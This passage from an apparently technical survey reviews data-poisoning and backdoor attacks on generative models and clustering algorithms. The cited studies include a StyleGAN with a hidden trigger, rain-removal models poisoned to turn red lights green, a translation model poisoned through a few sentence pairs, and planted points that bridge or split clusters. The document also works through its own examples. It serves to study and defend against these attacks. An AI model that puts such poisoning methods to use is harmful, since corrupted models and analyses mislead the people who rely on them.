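| BAAAN | 9.7 | 54.3 |
| Compromised from the start | 7.9 | 53.6 |
| Finished generator, altered | 7.0 | 51.5 |
| Finished generator, enlarged and altered | 7.0 | 51.6 |

All the attacked generators produced a recognisable devil's face when given the trigger. For the two attacks on finished generators, FID was almost the same as for the clean GAN on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on MNIST, because FID measures the ordinary output, which had hardly changed. Rawat and colleagues also drew a million ordinary samples from each generator, and for most attacks even the sample closest to the target looked nothing like it.

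A backdoor of this kind can't be perfectly hidden if ordinary sampling could reach the trigger code. A neural network's output changes continuously with its input, so codes very close to the trigger must also give abnormal images. Rawat and colleagues prove that the chance of drawing such a code is above zero, but it can be extremely small. In their example, the abnormal region consists of all codes whose 128 coordinates are positive, and a random code falls there with probability $2^{-128}$. A dataset made from random codes would therefore almost certainly contain no target image, and clustering it would give nearly the same groups as before. The backdoor matters if the attacker can choose the codes or predict the random numbers that produce them.

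The attacks also worked on larger models. Rawat and colleagues altered a trained StyleGAN, which generates faces, so that one input code, the trigger, produced a stop sign. Pixel values in the model's ordinary outputs changed by just over 2% on average. The alteration took less than a day on a single graphics card, compared with more than 41 days for training the original. Another altered model, which generates Bach-style piano music, produced a drum sound when given its trigger.

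The hidden output can also be a range of images. In one experiment, a generator of handwritten digits produced many different pictures of clothing when half of the coordinates in its input code were zero. A user who gave it normal random codes would still see only digits.

### Hidden changes planted through paired data

Some generators take an image and return an improved version. They are trained on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, so an attacker who alters the pairs can specify what the model should do with a particular input. Ding, Tian and colleagues used this to make image-restoration models carry out a second, hidden task (*Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*).

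One of the models that Ding and colleagues poisoned removes raindrops from photographs taken by a car's camera, and trains with a discriminator as a GAN does. After they altered 6.25% of the training pairs, the model also turned red traffic lights green, or changed a speed limit of 30 km/h to 80 km/h. In another version, the light changed colour only when a certain cartoon pattern appeared with it. Two standard measures of image quality, SSIM and PSNR, fell by at most 0.4% and 1.6% respectively on raindrop removal.

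A second model, which sharpens low-resolution images and trains without a discriminator, learned similar changes when 20% of its pairs were poisoned, and its image quality fell by less than 0.2%. Ding and colleagues also attacked a translation model, which learned to translate "Falling rock" as a speed limit of 100 km/h after they added only 0.03% poisoned sentence pairs. The dose needed evidently varies a great deal with the model and the task, but these experiments don't establish a minimum because smaller doses might also have worked.

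Ding and colleagues judged the hidden changes by measuring how much closer the altered traffic light or sign came to the attacker's target. They did not test whether a car's recognition system would have misread it. The evidence is stronger for traffic lights than for signs, whose similarity score improved by only 5 to 9%, perhaps because signs for 30 and 80 already look similar. The version without a trigger would be easy to discover, since anyone who tried the model on a red light would see the light turn green.

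Mohus, Li and Yang argue that existing backdoors in generative models all require the attacker to control the training or supply paired data. In *Invisible Threats in the Data*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) claim to have avoided any change to the model or its training. They hide a short string of text in some of the training images as noise too faint to see. But their attacker activates the backdoor by giving the model an image, so the method suits generators that take images as input. It doesn't remove the obstacle that Rawat and colleagues met with GANs that start from random codes.

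Generators may also lose a hidden pattern that they are supposed to copy. *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, presented in 2023, concerns models that learn several tasks in sequence and use a generator to recreate data from earlier tasks so that they don't forget those tasks. It reports that generative models are bad at reproducing triggers that differ from image to image. The attack uses this weakness to make the model forget earlier tasks while its accuracy on the current one stays high. This fits the partial transfer of correlations in the associative attack, since a generator can produce convincing images and still lose a relationship between their parts.

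Recent work on generators and hidden triggers has moved towards diffusion models. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) places an invisible trigger in images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, through the compressed representation from which the generator builds each image. The images keep their correct labels. The attack targets a model that trains on a mixture of real and generated images, not the generator itself. *VAGUEGAN* adds a hidden signal during the training of a GAN and then passes the GAN's images to a diffusion model. However, its GAN trained on a single source picture, so the experiment can't show what happens to the groups in a dataset or to the associations between features.

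## Experiments that poison clustering algorithms directly

A GAN reproduces the poison in its training data imperfectly, but a clustering algorithm run directly on the poisoned data receives the attacker's points unchanged. A few well-placed points can change how the algorithm groups hundreds of others. Most experiments of this kind compare the groups after the attack with the groups before it, rather than with the true classes, so their scores can't be converted into ACC.

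### The attacker's objective

*Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) defines the attacker's goal as changing how the original points are grouped. It clusters the data with and without the attack points, then compares how the two runs group the original points. The comparison excludes the added points because an attacker could otherwise score well with points that merely form their own cluster.

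Let $Y$ be a table with one row per original point and one column per cluster, with a 1 in the column of the point's cluster and 0 elsewhere. The entry of $YY^\top$ for points $i$ and $j$ is then 1 if they share a cluster and 0 if they don't. With $Y'$ for the grouping after the attack, the attacker maximises

$$d(Y,Y') = \|YY^\top - Y'Y'^\top\|_F$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Biggio and colleagues describe this as the number of pairs that are together in one grouping but not in the other. Strictly, it is the square root of twice that number, which makes no difference to which attack is best. The true classes appear nowhere in the formula, so breaking up a bad clustering counts as much as breaking up a good one.

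### Why a few points can join two groups

Single linkage merges groups according to the distance between their closest members, which makes it prone to chaining. Suppose the clean points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and at 4.8, 5.8, 6.8 and 7.8. With a cut-off of 1.5, the gap of 1.8 keeps the two groups apart. If an attacker adds a point at 3.9, which is 0.9 from each group, the algorithm merges all the points into one cluster. Of the 28 pairs of clean points, 16 were in separate clusters and are now in the same one, so $d = \sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$.

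Lowering the cut-off doesn't restore the two groups. It must fall below 0.9 to break the bridge, but neighbouring clean points are 1 apart, so each would become its own cluster. At a fixed cut-off, the number of points the attacker needs depends on the width of the gap, not the size of the groups, so one point at 3.9 would also have joined two groups of a million points each.

Biggio and colleagues built their attack on this weakness. Their attacker knew the data, the features, the algorithm and its settings, and added one point at a time. If the algorithm had found $k$ clusters, the attacker placed a point at the midpoint of one of the $k-1$ shortest links between them. The simplest version tried every midpoint and reran the clustering each time. Another version needed less computation because it estimated the effect with "soft" assignments, which give each point a probability of belonging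 to each cluster. It also favoured wider gaps between large clusters, which take several points to bridge.

After each addition, Biggio and colleagues set the number of clusters to whichever value kept the result closest to the clean grouping. A real user couldn't do this without already having the clean result, so the experiment probably understates the damage.

The artificial data consisted of banana-shaped groups in two dimensions. The malware samples had six features that describe their web traffic, such as the average length of the addresses they request. The digits were MNIST images of 0, 1 and 6, chosen from those closest to the average image of each digit. The table gives averages over five runs for the "soft" attack and for points placed at random.

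| Data | Clean points | Planted points | Pieces per original cluster, random | Pieces per original cluster, bridging | Original clusters per final cluster, bridging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 80 | 20 (20%) | 1.15 | 3.85 | 1.22 |
| Malware | 475 | 25 (5%) | 1.00 | 2.76 | 1.12 |
| Digits | 990 | 10 (1%) | 1.00 | 33.9 | 1.02 |

(The printed formulas for the last three columns take a maximum over clusters, but a value such as 1.02 with no variation between runs can only be an average.)

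The attack worked by joining clusters, but its main effect was to split them, as the example on the line would suggest. To stay close to the clean grouping, the algorithm lowered the cut-off, which undid the bridges but also broke up the original clusters.

On the digits, the damage was already severe when the attacker controlled 0.2% of the data, or about two images. The number of clusters jumped at once from 3 to 100, the most that Biggio and colleagues allowed, so the figure of 33.9 pieces might have been higher without that limit. Almost every piece contained only one digit, so purity would have stayed high, but ACC would have fallen because it matches each digit with only one cluster. If the 100 pieces had been equal in size, ACC would have been about 0.03 and NMI about 0.39. Single linkage tends to leave one large piece and many tiny ones, so the real drop in ACC was probably smaller.

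Random points had no effect on the clustering of the malware or the digits. In the 784-dimensional space of the digit images, a random image lies far from everything else and ends up in its own cluster. High dimensionality protects against random points but not against bridges, which in this experiment looked like plausible blends of a 0 and a 6 or of a 1 and a 6.

Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who wants to hide points instead of disrupting the rest. They took 100 images of the digit 3 and moved each one towards the nearest 6. At a distance of about 3 to 4, where the altered images still looked much like 3s, the algorithm put them all in the cluster of 6s. Moving them further made the attack less successful, because some of the altered images had served as a bridge for the others. Without that bridge, the algorithm could separate the two digits again.

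### A working malware tool

In the digit experiment, the attacker could create any image the attack required. An attacker has less freedom with malware, because the planted program must exist and still do harm, or nobody will collect it. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014), in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, tested the attack under this constraint on Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malicious programs by what they do when they run. Malheur records which kinds of system call a program makes as a list of yes-or-no features.

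The attacker started from real malware and could only add actions to it. The midpoint between two programs usually doesn't exist in such data, so the attack copied one program and added actions from the other until the copy was about equally far from both. The attacker again knew everything, including the cut-off. Malheur used single linkage.

The dataset had 3,131 samples collected up to 2009, half of which were used only to set the cut-off. Malheur initially found 40 clusters in the other half. Planting programs equal to 2% of the data, roughly 30 samples, reduced the number of clusters to 5, and planting 5% reduced it to 1. In this experiment the planted programs merged clusters instead of splitting them, most likely because the cut-off stayed at the value set beforehand.

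The attack worked less well on 657 newer malware samples, from 2013, and never merged all the clusters. There were fewer features to manipulate, so the planted programs often ended up too far from the clusters they were meant to connect. The objective still reached 250 for the 329 samples under attack. The study describes this as 250 changed pairs, but by its own formula it corresponds to about 31,000 of the 54,000 possible pairs (58%), so the attack did considerably more damage than the study suggests.

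### Altering a single sample

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues expected algorithms based on averages, such as k-means, to resist poisoning better than single linkage, but didn't test them. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra, 2019) tested such algorithms against an attacker who changes one existing sample and adds none. The paper calls the attack "spill-over" because it aims to make unaltered samples switch clusters.

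K-means chooses centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. Squaring gives remote points a large influence, since one point at distance 10 contributes as much to the sum as 100 points at distance 1. An attacker free to plant extreme values can exploit this, as the next section shows. Chhabra and colleagues required that the altered sample not look like an outlier, which makes the attack's effect much smaller.

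Their proof shows where this effect comes from. Take a sample $x$ from a cluster with $n_1$ points and centre $c_1$, and move it to the centre of the other cluster. The other centre stays where it is, while the first becomes

$$c_1' = \frac{n_1c_1-x}{n_1-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c_1-c_1' = \frac{x-c_1}{n_1-1}$$

The first centre moves away from where $x$ used to be, and the boundary between the clusters moves about half as far. In a cluster of 100 points, removing a sample that lies 5 units from the centre in the direction of the other cluster shifts the centre by 0.05 and the boundary by about 0.025. Only clean points in the narrow strip between the old and new boundaries switch clusters, and the strip is even narrower when the cluster is larger. The theorem proves that spill-over can happen, but not that it happens often.

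In the experiments, the attacker had the data and could rerun the clustering but didn't know the algorithm. The attack picked the sample closest to the other cluster's centre and searched for the change that altered the grouping most, as measured by the distance $d(Y,Y')$ from the 2013 study. The table shows how many samples switched clusters as a result.

| Algorithm | Data | Samples | Switched |
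|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | Digits 4 and 1 (UCI) | 363 | 24 |
| Ward | Digits 9 and 8 (UCI) | 354 | 21 |
| Ward | Digits 4 and 1 (MNIST) | 400 | 11 |
| Ward | Digits 3 and 2 (MNIST) | 400 | 2 |
| K-means | Two kinds of wheat seed | 140 | 2 |
| K-means | Two hand postures | 400 | 5 |

The k-means counts include the altered sample, so only one other seed and four other hand postures changed clusters. These small numbers are consistent with the narrow strip in the calculation.

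Ward's method, which did worse on the UCI digits, is a hierarchical algorithm like single linkage. At each step it merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total squared distance between samples and their cluster centres. Chhabra and colleagues offer no theory for its weakness, but a likely reason is that merges can't be undone. If one altered sample changes an early choice between two nearly equal merges, a whole branch of the hierarchy can end up in a different cluster.

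A later experiment supports this explanation. In *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020) repeated the attack on the UCI digits with their own search method, running it 20 times at each of several noise limits. Exactly 24 of the 4s and 1s switched every time, as did exactly 21 of the 9s and 8s. Such constant numbers would be surprising if the samples switched one by one.

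Cinà and colleagues also found a flaw in the original test. Some of the altered images contained pixel values brighter than the image format allows. The attack still worked when the values were restricted to the permitted range, but the count fell from 24 to 21 for the UCI 4s and 1s, and from 11 to 9 for the same digits in MNIST.

### A more general black-box attack

Cinà and colleagues designed an attack that can alter many samples at once. The attacker needs the data and the ability to submit it for clustering, but doesn't need to know the clustering algorithm. A genetic algorithm starts with a random pattern of changes, then repeatedly mixes and mutates earlier patterns, favoring those that do the most damage with the fewest and smallest changes. Each attack used 110 queries.

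To measure damage, they used adjusted mutual information (AMI), a relative of NMI with a correction for chance:

$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{I-\mathbb{E}[I]}{\max(H_1,H_2)-\mathbb{E}[I]}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the groupings before and after the attack, $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is its expected value by chance, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of the two groupings. A score of 1 means the attack did not change the grouping, and a score of 0 means the new grouping is unrelated to the old one.

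Cinà and colleagues attacked Ward's method, spectral clustering and k-means++, a version of k-means that spreads out its starting centres. Spectral clustering builds a graph of similarities between the points and groups them by their position in it. The data included 800 pictures of ankle boots and 800 of shirts from Fashion-MNIST, and the attacker could alter up to 60% of the boots, or 30% of all the images. AMI fell for all three algorithms as the changes grew. K-means++ was more robust than spectral clustering, and the difference was larger on CIFAR-10, where a pretrained neural network first turned the photographs into features. These features improved the clustering of clean images but did not protect it from the attack.

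The clearest numbers come from a direct comparison of the genetic attack with the spill-over attack, in which each could alter only one sample. On the MNIST digits 3 and 2, with Ward's method and the same limit on the change to any pixel, spill-over altered 413 pixels and made 2 images switch clusters, while the genetic attack altered about 30 pixels and made 12 switch. On the two datasets clustered with k-means, both attacks made the same number of samples switch, although the genetic attack changed about one of the nine hand coordinates instead of all nine. The better search did much more damage to Ward's method but no more to k-means, which suggests that an attacker who may alter only one inconspicuous sample can do little damage to k-means.

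Cinà and colleagues also tested whether the attack works without access to the victim's data. They prepared the poisoned images using one random sample of Fashion-MNIST and tested them on another. The attack still lowered AMI, so an attacker who can collect similar data may not need the exact dataset.

### Density thresholds

DBSCAN, a widely used algorithm, defines clusters by density. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of points. Any point with at least that many points within the radius is a core point, and core points within the radius of each other join the same cluster. In the original version, any other point within the radius of a core point joins its cluster, and the remaining points count as noise.

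With a density threshold, an attacker needs more points to bridge two clusters but can still do it. Suppose the radius is 1, the minimum is five points, and the gap between two clusters is 3. Under single linkage with a cut-off of 1, two evenly spaced points would bridge the gap. Under DBSCAN, two isolated points might not have enough neighbours to count as core points, but two tight groups of five would. The number of points needed rises with the minimum but doesn't depend on the size of the clusters. An attacker who can alter existing points can also thin out a region until its density falls just below the threshold and its points become noise.

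In *Sonic*, Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues (2024) attacked this family of methods, in particular HDBSCAN\*, which extends DBSCAN by finding suitable densities for different parts of the data. When its minimum number of points is set to one, HDBSCAN\* behaves like single linkage. Their attacker knows the algorithm and moves some points of one cluster towards another, using a genetic search much like that of Cinà and colleagues. Sonic's novelty is that it speeds up the attack by evaluating each attempt with an approximate version of HDBSCAN\* that updates only the altered points. This made it 27 times faster than attacking HDBSCAN\* itself when the attacker altered 1% of 4,000 MNIST images.

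Villani and colleagues then ran other algorithms on the same poisoned data. They also report the difference between each score and the score under a slower attack aimed directly at that algorithm. The "direct" columns below are calculated from these differences. The MNIST images show the digits 0 and 4. The newsgroup data are about 2,300 online messages on four topics. In the newsgroup test, the attacker could alter 10% of the points and change each value by more than in the MNIST test. All scores are AMI.

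| Algorithm | MNIST, 1%: Sonic | MNIST, 1%: direct | Newsgroups, 10%: Sonic | Newsgroups, 10%: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN\* | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| DBSCAN | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Ward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

On MNIST, altering 40 images destroyed the clusters of the three methods that can form chains but barely changed those of the other three. Complete linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their most distant members, and average linkage uses the average distance between members, so a thin bridge of points has little effect on either. The direct attacks confirm that this resistance comes from the methods themselves and not just from Sonic having targeted a different algorithm.

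On the newsgroups data, Ward's method kept an AMI of 0.93 under Sonic, but an attack designed for Ward's method reduced this to 0.58. Anyone who tested the method only with poison made for HDBSCAN\* would greatly overestimate its safety. Complete linkage is also vulnerable, and Biggio and co-workers published an attack on it in 2014.

The MNIST result for Ward's method seems to contradict the spill-over experiment, in which one altered image made 24 digits switch. The difference is probably due to the data. Villani and colleagues used only the 2,000 images closest to the centre of each digit, and a 0 is easy to tell from a 4, so hardly any image was near the boundary. Biggio and colleagues had also selected typical digits in 2013. This left gaps between the clusters for an attacker to bridge, but it gives little evidence about data in which the clusters already touch.

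The scoring method may make the density-based methods look somewhat worse. Villani and colleagues gave every noise point its own label, because otherwise points that an attack had turned into noise together would still count as a group, and AMI would understate the damage. This is sensible, but it means that a cluster that loses many points to noise scores badly even if its remaining points are still together. A user who treats noise as "undecided" might consider that less serious than a wrong grouping.

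### Attacks on finished deep clustering models

Deep clustering uses a neural network to group images or to turn them into features that are easier to group. In *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022) used a GAN to attack six such models and a commercial service. The generator learned to make a small change to each image that would cause an already trained model to put it in the wrong group, while the discriminator kept the altered images looking natural. The attack did not poison the GAN or the clustering models.

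The attacker didn't know which model was in use but could see the probabilities it assigned to each cluster. SPICE, the most accurate of the six models, had an ACC of 0.94 on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The attack lowered its ACC to 0.16, and SPICE put most images in the cluster for cats.

The commercial service was Face++, which sorts photographs by person. It returns only the final groups, so Chhabra and colleagues trained the generator against an openly available model instead and submitted the resulting images to Face++. The test used 280 photographs, ten each of 28 people. Average NMI over ten random selections of photographs fell from about 0.97 to about 0.62.

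These drops are large, but they don't measure the effect of poisoning. The attacker altered every image in the test set, so the results can't show whether untouched images would be grouped differently, or what altering only 1% or 5% of the images would do. The attack was also evasion rather than poisoning, since the models stayed the same. Chhabra and colleagues make this distinction too, and explain that they attacked the inputs because deep clustering models normally aren't retrained after deployment.

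Poisoning a deep clustering model during training is closer to what could happen to ClusterGAN. Villani and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Zhang and Tang that poisons two such models. Deep k-means learns features and k-means clusters together, and VaDE is a generative model that learns to produce data and cluster it at the same time. VaDE isn't a GAN, but of the attacks described here, Zhang and Tang's comes closest to poisoning a generative model in order to damage its clusters.

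## How a poisoned GAN can produce wrong clusters

In the attacks on clustering algorithms, the victim clustered the attacker's points directly. If the attacker instead poisons a GAN's training data, the poison affects the clusters only through what the GAN learns. No one appears to have published an experiment that poisons a GAN and then measures the resulting clusters. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang suggest that their attack could extend to clustering, but they did not test this. The review by Mohus and Li found poisoning attacks on most types of unsupervised learning, so the gap is in experiments that combine GAN poisoning with clustering.

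The rest of this section is therefore inference, based on three constructed examples and on experiments with clean GANs that happen to create similar conditions. Poison could affect the clusters that some GANs assign through their latent code, or the clusters that an analyst finds in a GAN's synthetic samples and then applies to real data.

### Reading clusters from the latent code

An ordinary GAN's latent code is a list of random numbers drawn from a single bell-shaped distribution. One could try to cluster real images by finding the code that reproduces each one and grouping the codes. Mukherjee, Asnani and colleagues (2018), in *ClusterGAN*, found that this works badly. If the search succeeds, the codes of real images look like random draws from that distribution, which form no groups.

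An earlier model, *InfoGAN* (2016), added a discrete part to the code and a network that recovers it from the image. In most of its experiments, this network shared all its layers but the last with the discriminator. ClusterGAN adapted the idea for clustering. Its code is

$$z = (z_n, z_c), \qquad z_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 0.1^2 I), \qquad z_c \in \{e_1,\dots,e_K\}$$

where $e_k$ is a list of $K$ numbers with a 1 in place $k$ and 0 elsewhere, and all $K$ lists are equally likely. For MNIST, $z_n$ has 30 numbers and $K$ is 10. The small spread of $z_n$ keeps the ten groups of codes far apart. After training, each discrete code mostly produces one digit, with $z_n$ supplying the variation in handwriting.

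A third network, the encoder $E$, takes an image and estimates both parts of its code. The simplest way to assign a real image to a cluster is to choose the discrete code that the encoder considers most likely. All three networks train together on

$$\min_{G,E}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))] + \beta_n\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\|z_n-E_n(G(z))\|^2 + \beta_c\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,H\big(z_c,E_c(G(z))\big)$$

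The first two terms are the Wasserstein objective, with $D$ as the critic and $G(z)$ as the image generated from code $z$. The third term penalises errors in recovering $z_n$. The fourth term uses the cross-entropy $H$, which is large when the encoder gives a low probability to the discrete code that the generator used. For MNIST, Mukherjee and colleagues set both weights, $\beta_n$ and $\beta_c$, to 10.

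The encoder trains only on generated images, because only these have known codes. It can group real images correctly only if the generated images resemble them. Poison that changes which images the generator produces from a code therefore changes what the encoder learns to recognise.

ClusterGAN's scores on clean data were good for 2018.

| Data | ACC | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
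| Fashion-MNIST | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Digits written on a tablet | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Gene activity of eight cell types | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Mukherjee and colleagues trained five models for each dataset and kept the one that did best on labelled validation data, so a typical run probably scored lower than the one they kept. Someone with only unlabelled data could not select a model this way. On CIFAR-10, the codes corresponded to features such as a blue background, which is common to images of airplanes, birds and ships.

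The survey *Deep Clustering* (2022) describes several other GAN-based clustering methods. Some combine a GAN with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. An autoencoder normally trains on real data, so the calculations below may not apply to those methods.

### Constructed example: poison fills one of ten codes

Suppose the clean data have ten equally common classes, and the attacker adds images of an unrelated kind until they make up 10% of the training set. Each clean class then makes up 9%. ClusterGAN has ten codes and uses each for 10% of its output. If it copies the training data exactly and one code produces only poison, the other nine codes must produce all ten clean classes.

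An encoder that perfectly reverses the generator maps clean images only to those nine codes. ACC matches each code to one class, which leaves one class unmatched. At least a tenth of the clean images count as wrong, so ACC is at most 90%.

To reach 90%, each of the nine codes must hold one complete class and an equal part of the tenth. Other arrangements score lower. For example, if the classes are placed in a row and each code starts where the last one stopped, the first code holds all 9 points of class 1 and 1 point of class 2, where a point is 1% of the training set. The second code holds 8 points of class 2 and 2 of class 3, and so on. The largest pieces in the nine codes are then 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 points, which add up to 65 of the 90 clean points, so ACC is 72%.

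If the poison makes up less than 10% but still stays in one code, that code has room for some clean images. The highest possible ACC is then

$$1-\frac{0.9\,\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

which is about 95% for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 99% for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

Mukherjee and colleagues came close to testing this example when they trained ClusterGAN on clean MNIST with the wrong number of codes.

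| Number of codes | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Ten clean classes had to share nine codes, as in the example, and the measured score of 0.80 falls between the two calculated values, 0.72 and 0.90. The score for seven codes is harder to explain, because seven clusters can't score above 0.70 on ten equal classes. MNIST's digits are not quite equally common, which could account for part of the excess, but the clusters may also not have matched the codes one-to-one.

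The effect could be smaller in a real GAN. If the GAN learns only half of the 10% poison, poison makes up about 5% of the output and the limit rises to about 95%. If it learns none of the poison, there is no harm. Poison spread evenly over the ten codes could also be harmless, since each code would still have exactly enough room for one clean class. Images unlike any of the classes are probably more likely to get a code of their own, because a generator's output changes continuously as $z_n$ varies and can't easily switch between unrelated images within a single code.

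A user who happened to choose eleven codes would nearly avoid the problem. Each code would produce 9.1% of the output, almost exactly the size of a clean class, and the eleventh code would produce the poisoned samples. But the user has no reason to add a code, and adding one lowered ACC by 0.05 on clean MNIST.

A dropped mode could make the damage worse. If the generator stopped producing one of the clean classes, the encoder would never train on anything resembling that class and would have to assign the class's real images to some other code.

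### Clean GANs with the wrong proportions

The attacker can also plant ordinary images of an existing class. This creates no new group but changes the sizes of the existing ones, so they no longer match the equally likely codes. As in the theory section, planting 10% copies of one of two equal classes changes their shares to 55% and 45%. Each code still produces half of the output, so 5 of the larger class's 55 percentage points fall under the other code. One in eleven clean images from that class therefore ends up in the wrong cluster, and ACC on the clean data is about 95%.

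Mishra, Jayendran and Prathosh (2020), in *Effect of The Latent Structure on Clustering with GANs*, proved that a GAN's output can't have the same cluster sizes as the data unless the codes have matching probabilities. They tested the effect of a mismatch, with no attacker involved, on datasets they had made unbalanced. They compared a ClusterGAN-type model, whose codes were equally likely, with a model whose codes followed the true class proportions.

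The third column of the table is a calculation, not a result from the study. It gives the highest possible ACC if the images divide among the codes exactly in proportion to the codes' probabilities. For a 70:30 split, one code holds 50% of the images, all from the larger class. The other holds the remaining 20% from that class and the 30% from the smaller class, so ACC is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

| Data | Class proportions | Calculated limit, equal codes | Measured, equal codes | Measured, matching codes |
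|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits 3 and 5 | 70:30 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| MNIST digits 3 and 5 | 90:10 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| MNIST, five groups | 40:30:10:10:10 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST, five groups | 30:30:20:10:10 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 frogs and planes | 70:30 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| CelebA, black hair or not | 76:24 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

The calculation is close to the measured score in three of the six cases. It predicts too low a score for the 90:10 digits, so a trained network evidently doesn't have to follow the codes' probabilities exactly. The measured 0.77 is still worse than the 0.90 that a user would get by putting every image in one cluster. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the classes were hard to separate even with matching codes.

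An attacker who starts with two equal classes would need planted images to make up 40% of the final set to reach a 70:30 split. These experiments therefore support the mechanism, but they correspond to very large attacks.

In *Elastic-InfoGAN*, Ojha, Singh and colleagues (2019) found a much smaller effect. They trained InfoGAN on 50 randomly unbalanced versions of MNIST, generated 1,000 images from each code, and compared the codes with the labels that a classifier gave the images. NMI was 0.777 when the codes were equally likely and 0.783 when they followed the true class proportions. On pictures of chairs, using the true proportions lowered NMI from 0.253 to 0.174.

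InfoGAN may produce wrong clusters because it can group digits by features other than their identity, such as rotation, even when the proportions are correct. NMI on MNIST rose to 0.836 when the model learned the proportions. It reached 0.889 when Ojha and colleagues also trained the model to treat slightly altered versions of the same image alike. Wrong proportions are therefore only one of several possible causes of bad clusters, and damage from poisoning could be hard to distinguish from a clean GAN's errors.

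### Clustering synthetic samples

An organisation that can't share its records may train a GAN on them and publish synthetic ones instead. An analyst can run k-means on the synthetic records and later assign each real record to the nearest centre. The analyst never handles the training data and so can't inspect any records an attacker has planted there, though those records could affect the clusters.

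This use of GANs works to some degree on clean data. *Relational Data Synthesis using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) reports that, on its measure, GANs preserved the clustering structure of tables ten to a hundred times better than two alternative methods. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Synthetic Trip Data Generation in Public Transport* (2025) compared cluster centres from real and synthetic journeys. The centres from CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables, were closer to the real ones than those from models with added privacy protection.

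*Assessing Generative Models for Structured Data* (2025) clustered the columns of a table by how strongly they depend on one another, and found that CTGAN's synthetic data did not give the same clusters as the real data. On a credit dataset, the synthetic data had three clusters instead of two. On census data, the number of clusters matched, but "occupation" was grouped with income instead of with sex and relationship. Clustering columns is a different task from clustering records, but the result shows that a GAN can distort clusters even without an attacker.

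### Constructed example: distant poison merges two clusters

The next example uses the two-point data from the theory section, with 45% of the training set at −2, 45% at +2 and 10% poison at a distance $d$ to the right of 0. Suppose the GAN copies this mixture exactly, and an analyst who expects two clusters runs k-means with $k = 2$ on the output.

Under the k-means objective, putting two point masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ in the same cluster at a distance $s$ from each other costs

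$$\frac{m_1m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,s^2$$

The analyst wants the grouping that keeps −2 and +2 apart and puts the poison, located at $d$, with +2. This grouping has a squared error of $\frac{0.45\times0.1}{0.55}(d-2)^2$, or about $0.082(d-2)^2$. The alternative gives the poison its own cluster and merges the two true groups, with a squared error of $\frac{0.45\times0.45}{0.9}\times 4^2 = 3.6$ wherever the poison lies.

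| | Poison at 6 | Poison at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost with true groups apart | 1.3 | 26.5 |
| Cost with true groups merged | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| ACC on clean data for the cheaper grouping | 100% | 50% |

The costs are equal at $d \approx 8.6$. Beyond that, the centres lie at 0 and $d$, all the real data fall in the first cluster, and ACC drops from 100% to 50%. For other contamination fractions, the same calculation puts the threshold at

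$$d = 2+2\sqrt{\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the poison has to lie beyond 22. A small amount of poison is enough if it lies far enough away, but pixel values are bounded, so an image can't lie arbitrarily far from the others.

The result also depends on where k-means starts. With poison between 4 and 24, both groupings are stable, and the algorithm stays with whichever it reaches first. Starting with centres at −2 and +2 keeps the true groups apart even with poison at 20, but an unlucky start could merge them with poison at 6. Users normally run k-means several times and keep the result with the smallest total squared distance from points to their centres, which favours the attacker when the poison lies beyond 8.6.

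If the GAN only partly learns the poison, so that poison makes up just 5% of its output, the threshold rises to 11.2 and poison at 10 would no longer work. A more robust version of k-means that discards the most distant tenth of the points could drop the poison and recover both groups. Setting $k = 3$ also keeps the clean groups separate, because the poison gets its own cluster. According to *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a good clustering algorithm should find all the clusters in poisoned data, including the fake ones. The attack therefore works best against someone who fixes the number of clusters in advance, as ClusterGAN also requires.

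The GAN could cause the same damage without generating any poison points. The shift-only generator from the theory section, trained with a linear critic, moves both of its groups by $0.1d$, so k-means on its output draws the boundary halfway between them, at $0.1d$. Once $d$ exceeds 20, the boundary lies to the right of both real groups, and ACC is again 50%. An analyst looking at the synthetic data would see two tidy clusters and no outliers. Modern image generators are much less restricted, so such a uniform shift is unlikely in practice.

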